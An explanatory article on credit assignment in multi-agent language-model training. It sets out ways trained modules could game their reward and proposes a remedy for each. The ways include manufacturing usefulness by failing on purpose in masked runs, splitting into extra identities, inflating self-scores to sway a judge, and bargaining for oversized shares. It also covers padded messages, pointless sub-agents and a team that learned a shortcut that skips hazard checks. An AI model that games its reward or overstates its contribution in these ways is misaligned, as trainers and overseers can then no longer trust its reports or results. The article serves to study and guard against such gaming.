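| Search module's choice | Credit on question 1 | Credit on question 2 | Team's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
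| Saves the year in the notebook | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sends it only to the solver, twice | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the search module saves the year in the notebook, the team can answer the second question without the module, so the module loses a point of credit. The score without the module then depends on what the module did earlier, so it is no longer a valid baseline. Removing the module from both questions at once fixes this, because its credit is then 2 whether or not it saves the year.

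These are inferences from how the credit works, and no published study appears to have observed them arising in training. The *Stronger-MAS* agents mostly failed when researchers swapped them, but different skills and a private format would explain that equally well. To test for a private format, a designer could have another model paraphrase the planner's messages. Paraphrasing should break a code that depends on exact wording but leave a clear question usable. Training the solver on messages from several planners would also make it harder for a private format to develop.

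### Exploiting the default

A module can earn credit for a useless message if its credit is measured against a blank message that makes the next module fail. For example, a pipeline that writes code might include an optional reviewer. When the reviewer has nothing to add, the deployed pipeline skips it and succeeds 60% of the time. But the trainer calculates the reviewer's credit by inserting a blank review, which the next module handles badly, so success falls to 20%. Writing "Looks fine" keeps success at 60% and earns the reviewer $0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$. If the trainer gives a skipped reviewer no credit, staying silent earns 0, so training would teach the reviewer to comment every time.

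The bias from removing a module's message has been measured, but nobody seems to have reported a module learning to exploit it. In most pipelines a module has little opportunity to do so, because a blank that confuses the next module inflates the credit of good and bad messages alike. The bias matters when a module can choose whether to take part, or when a designer compares credits between modules.

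The simplest remedy is to make the counterfactual run match what the deployed pipeline does when the module is absent. CCPO's solo runs do this for its Thinker, but Chen and colleagues point out that the method is defined only for a chain of two agents. In a longer chain, the designer has to decide what every later module reads when an earlier one is missing. It helps to compare several such default inputs. If a module's credit changed greatly between a blank and a neutral message such as "No comments", that would suggest that much of the credit comes from the format.

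### Manufactured usefulness

A planner whose reward depends on its workers' credit can gain by making them look more useful than they are. SHARP's planner earns a bonus proportional to the average positive credit of its workers. To calculate that credit, the trainer masks a worker's reply but leaves the planner's earlier text in place, and that text can affect how well the planner does without the reply.

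Suppose the planner can recall the right answer in 60% of runs, and a worker's reply raises its accuracy to 90%. If the runs with and without the reply are independent, the reply changes a wrong answer to a right one in $0.9 \times 0.4$, or 36%, of cases. If the planner instead writes "I will not answer without a search result" before delegating, and declines to answer when the reply is masked, the worker appears decisive in 90% of cases. With a constant of 1, the planner's bonus rises from 0.36 to 0.90, although final accuracy has not changed. Ordinary policy gradients can reinforce this trick, unlike the private format, because the sentence that lowers the masked score is part of the text the planner wrote in the original run.

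*Who Deserves the Reward?* gives an example of a planner recognising a masked run. Asked what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931, the planner used a worker's search results to answer 92%, which was correct. In the masked run, it wrote that the tool's response was masked and answered 85% from memory. The planner was not manufacturing usefulness, because it still tried to answer, but a planner that recognises the mask could learn to respond differently to it. To prevent this, a separate model with fixed weights could answer the masked runs from the question and the other workers' replies, without seeing the planner's reasoning.

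The bonus can also reward a planner for delegating a question it answers just as well alone. If the planner is right half the time with or without a worker, chance alone makes the full run right and the masked run wrong in a quarter of cases. The reverse happens equally often, so the worker's average credit is zero. But the bonus counts only positive credits, so the planner still receives 0.25 on average. A planner that always knows the answer and gives it in the masked run too gets no bonus, because the worker's credit is never positive. Averaging each worker's credit over several runs before discarding negative values would reduce the bonus that comes from chance.

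Chance probably accounts for only part of the useful work that SHARP reported. SHARP found positive credit for 13% of workers and negative credit for 4.4%. If chance produces positive and negative credit equally often, it explains at most 4.4 of the 13 percentage points.

Needless delegation is better documented in orchestrators that earn a bonus for running sub-agents in parallel. They start sub-agents that do nothing useful in order to collect the bonus. Zhang calls this pseudo-parallelism and lists it among the failures reported in published work on multi-agent training. Moonshot's remedy for Kimi was to reward completed subtasks as well and phase out both bonuses. Similarly, agents that earn a reward for each successful tool call make redundant calls. MATPO, the shared-reward system that SHARP outperformed, makes the tool reward depend on the final outcome.

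Kimi's trainer rewards delegation that happened, whereas a counterfactual would show whether the orchestrator could have managed without it. Zhang notes that we can't tell this from the record of a successful run. Running the same task with delegation turned off would show it, but this requires extra runs.

### Splitting into several identities

Shapley values divide credit among a list of modules, so a module may be able to get more credit by appearing on the list several times. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in markets for training data, where one supplier can register under several names.

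Their basic example carries over to a pipeline. Suppose a searcher and a writer are both necessary for a score of 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The searcher then becomes two modules, one that finds page titles and one that fetches the pages. All three modules are now necessary, so each gets 1/3 and the two halves of the searcher collect 2/3 between them. The work and the score are the same as before. In general, if $n$ modules are all necessary and one splits into $k$ necessary parts, its total credit is multiplied by

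$$\frac{nk}{n + k - 1}.$$

With $n = 2$ and $k = 2$, this is 4/3. Burnat and Davidson use the example to prove that no method can both assign exact Shapley values to every listed module and guarantee that a module never gains credit by splitting.

Splitting can backfire, however. The table shows the total credit of a searcher that splits, in three situations.

| Situation | No split | Two identities | Five identities |
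|---|---|---|---|
| A writer is also necessary, and so is every part of the searcher | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| A writer is also necessary, but any one copy of the searcher is enough | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| A rival searcher finds the same facts, which are worth 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the copies compete with each other and the writer gains. In the last row, the copies take credit from the rival. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves a general version of the last result. When a module adds no more to a larger team than to a smaller one, adding a redundant copy never lowers its total Shapley payment. In voting games, splitting can either raise or lower a player's power. In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), a player gains a third by splitting into two and loses two thirds by splitting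 into five. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) finds that splitting cannot raise the large players' combined Shapley power above twice their share of the votes.

Difference rewards react even more strongly, since they credit each of two necessary halves in full and give two identical copies nothing.

A module in a fixed pipeline cannot split, because the designer chooses the modules. An orchestrator that creates its own sub-agents could split them if its reward grew with their total credit. SHARP's bonus gives little reason to split a necessary worker in two, since it averages the workers' credits instead of adding them. There seem to be no reports of trained language-model teams splitting for credit, so the risk to pipelines is still only inferred from the mathematics and from simulated data markets.

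Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group identities that appear to be copies and calculate credit for each group. In simulated attacks with duplicates and near-duplicates, suppliers under ordinary Shapley values earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly. Grouping reduced this to 0.96 times. Their similarity test cannot link two halves that have nothing in common, like the searcher's two parts. But the record of a pipeline's run shows which module created which sub-agent, so the designer can count an orchestrator's sub-agents for one subtask as a single module.

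Deducting credit for each extra identity also limits splitting. In the table's first row, the second identity adds 0.17 and the third another 0.08, so a deduction of 0.10 would remove any gain from going beyond two. The designer could instead use the Banzhaf value, which averages what a module adds over all possible teams, weighting every team equally. In the first row, splitting into two then leaves the searcher's total at 0.50, and splitting into five lowers it to 0.16. But Banzhaf values need not add up to the team's score. For example, when three modules are all necessary, each gets 1/4. Rescaling the credits so that they add up to 1 gives each module 1/3 and restores the gain from splitting.

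### Persuading a judge

Credit that comes from a judge's opinion gives a module another way to gain, which is to influence the judge. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* also introduces a companion to CCPO, Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization (SEPO), which replaces the counterfactual runs with scores that the Thinker and Solver give themselves and each other. An agent's self-score and its partner's score for it are combined into one number, $s_i$. Its share of the credit is $w_i = s_i/(s_1 + s_2)$, and its bonus $b_i$ is that share minus its average share over the group of runs on the same problem. The reward is

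$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.2\,b_i & \text{if the final answer is right,} \\ -1 - 0.2\,b_i & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

An external checker decides whether the answer is right. Since the bonus $b_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1, a right answer always earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most $-0.8$, however much credit an agent claims. A larger bonus also increases the penalty for a wrong answer, but claiming credit still raises an agent's average reward if the team is usually right. At 80% accuracy, for example, an agent that raises its bonus by 0.2 gains 0.04 in four runs out of five and loses 0.04 in the other. It could do better still by claiming credit only when the answer looks right.

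The bound is also weaker in training than the formula suggests. Suppose all four runs on a problem are correct, and the Thinker's share is 0.5 in three of them and 0.7 in the fourth. Its rewards are 0.99 three times and 1.03 once. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the runs get the same advantages as if only the fourth had been correct. On problems that the team always solves, differences in the Thinker's share are its only training signal. Leaving out the division would keep the effect small.

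The researchers claim no theoretical guarantee for SEPO and warn that self- and peer-scores can be "noisy or exploitable". They recommend reliable external checks and carefully calibrated scoring rules. With GSPO, SEPO matched shared reward on MATH500 for Olmo 3, at 87.0%, and beat it by 1.4 points for the smallest Qwen model. On AMC23, SEPO was 2.5 points better for Olmo 3 but 7.5 points worse for the Qwen model. The researchers did not report whether the agents' scores for themselves rose during training, so we can't tell from the study whether the agents learned to exploit self-scoring.

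Zhang reports related problems in debate-style systems. Agents write longer messages when a judge scores each message, and a judge from the same model family as the agents can drift along with them until its scores carry no information. Rewarding the resolution of a debate rather than each message removes the benefit of length. Drift is harder to prevent, but one method trains its critic on the verdicts of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which gives the critic a standard outside the language models.

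### Bargaining over credit

Agents can also negotiate their shares directly. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for language-model agents that each pursue their own reward. In a simple test, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, which lets another earn 10 by going through a door. Without a payment, neither has a reason to pull the lever. Dividing the net gain of 9 equally gives each agent 4.5, so the agent that uses the door pays the other 5.5.

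The agents announce their plans, propose payments, and accept or reject each other's offers. After the task, each estimates its own marginal contribution and argues for a share. This is the weak point, because each agent benefits from a high estimate of its own contribution. The paper's formula does not protect against inflated estimates. It applies Shapley weights, which add up to 1, to the same full-team contribution every time, so the result is just a difference reward. The record of the run also does not show what the team would have earned without the agent.

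Hua and colleagues tested the system in ChatDev, the simulated software company. The agents argued openly for themselves. The programmer said there would be no app without it, and the chief executive at first asked for 20% because its approval had started the project. Hua and colleagues compared the final shares with an estimate based on each agent's lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. The table gives some results for a body mass index calculator.

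| Agent | Final share | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 25% | 30.9–47.1% |
| Chief technology officer | 25% | 5.0–11.7% |
| Chief product officer | 20% | 5.4–14.4% |
| Code reviewer | 12% | 11.1–17.9% |

The technology officer made two of the six recorded decisions and received a share at least twice its estimated contribution. Persuasion may explain this, but the estimate could also be wrong, since it is based on output rather than on a test of what the team would have done without the agent. Counting lines of code also encourages agents to pad their code. On a second app, the shares were much closer to the estimates, and the chief executive ended with 5%.

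More bargaining helped in a game where four heroes fight a monster. One hero's share was 5 percentage points below its expected value after one round, but all four shares were within about 1 point of their expected values after three. A safer remedy would be to have someone outside the team calculate the contributions, so that the agents negotiate only over their plans.

Giving an agent too small a share of the reward can change what it does next. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave agents a choice between earning 0.35 on their own task and paying to discover a hazard that threatened another agent. With two agents and a cost of 0.10, helping was profitable for an agent only if it received more than 45% of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when it would lose 0.05 overall, and always helped when it would gain 0.05. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9%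 of the cases where it would lose, so a low share does not discourage every model. The agents knew their payoffs in advance, so the experiment tested how they respond to incentives, not what training would teach them.

### When the credit is correct but the job goes undone

The same game shows how a team can stop doing a job without manipulating the credit. In the full version, each agent must choose the best option that is not secretly unsafe, and only its partner can pay to find out which option that is. Malenfant used GEPA to improve the team's score. In this method, a model reviews its own scored attempts and rewrites its instructions. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which an agent paid for the information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

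The agents had found that the most attractive option in the practice cases was always the unsafe one, so they could succeed by taking the second most attractive. A difference reward for finding the hazard would correctly have been close to zero, because the team no longer needed that information. But success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between attractiveness and danger, and to 0% when the least attractive option was the unsafe one.

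Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, changes the cases used to measure credit. It builds pairs of cases that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can be right in both. It then replays each case with and without buying information and rewards the difference minus the cost. Across five models, the resulting instructions led agents to keep buying information under all three patterns. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 also used the information almost perfectly, while the smaller open-weight models often failed to act on the warnings.
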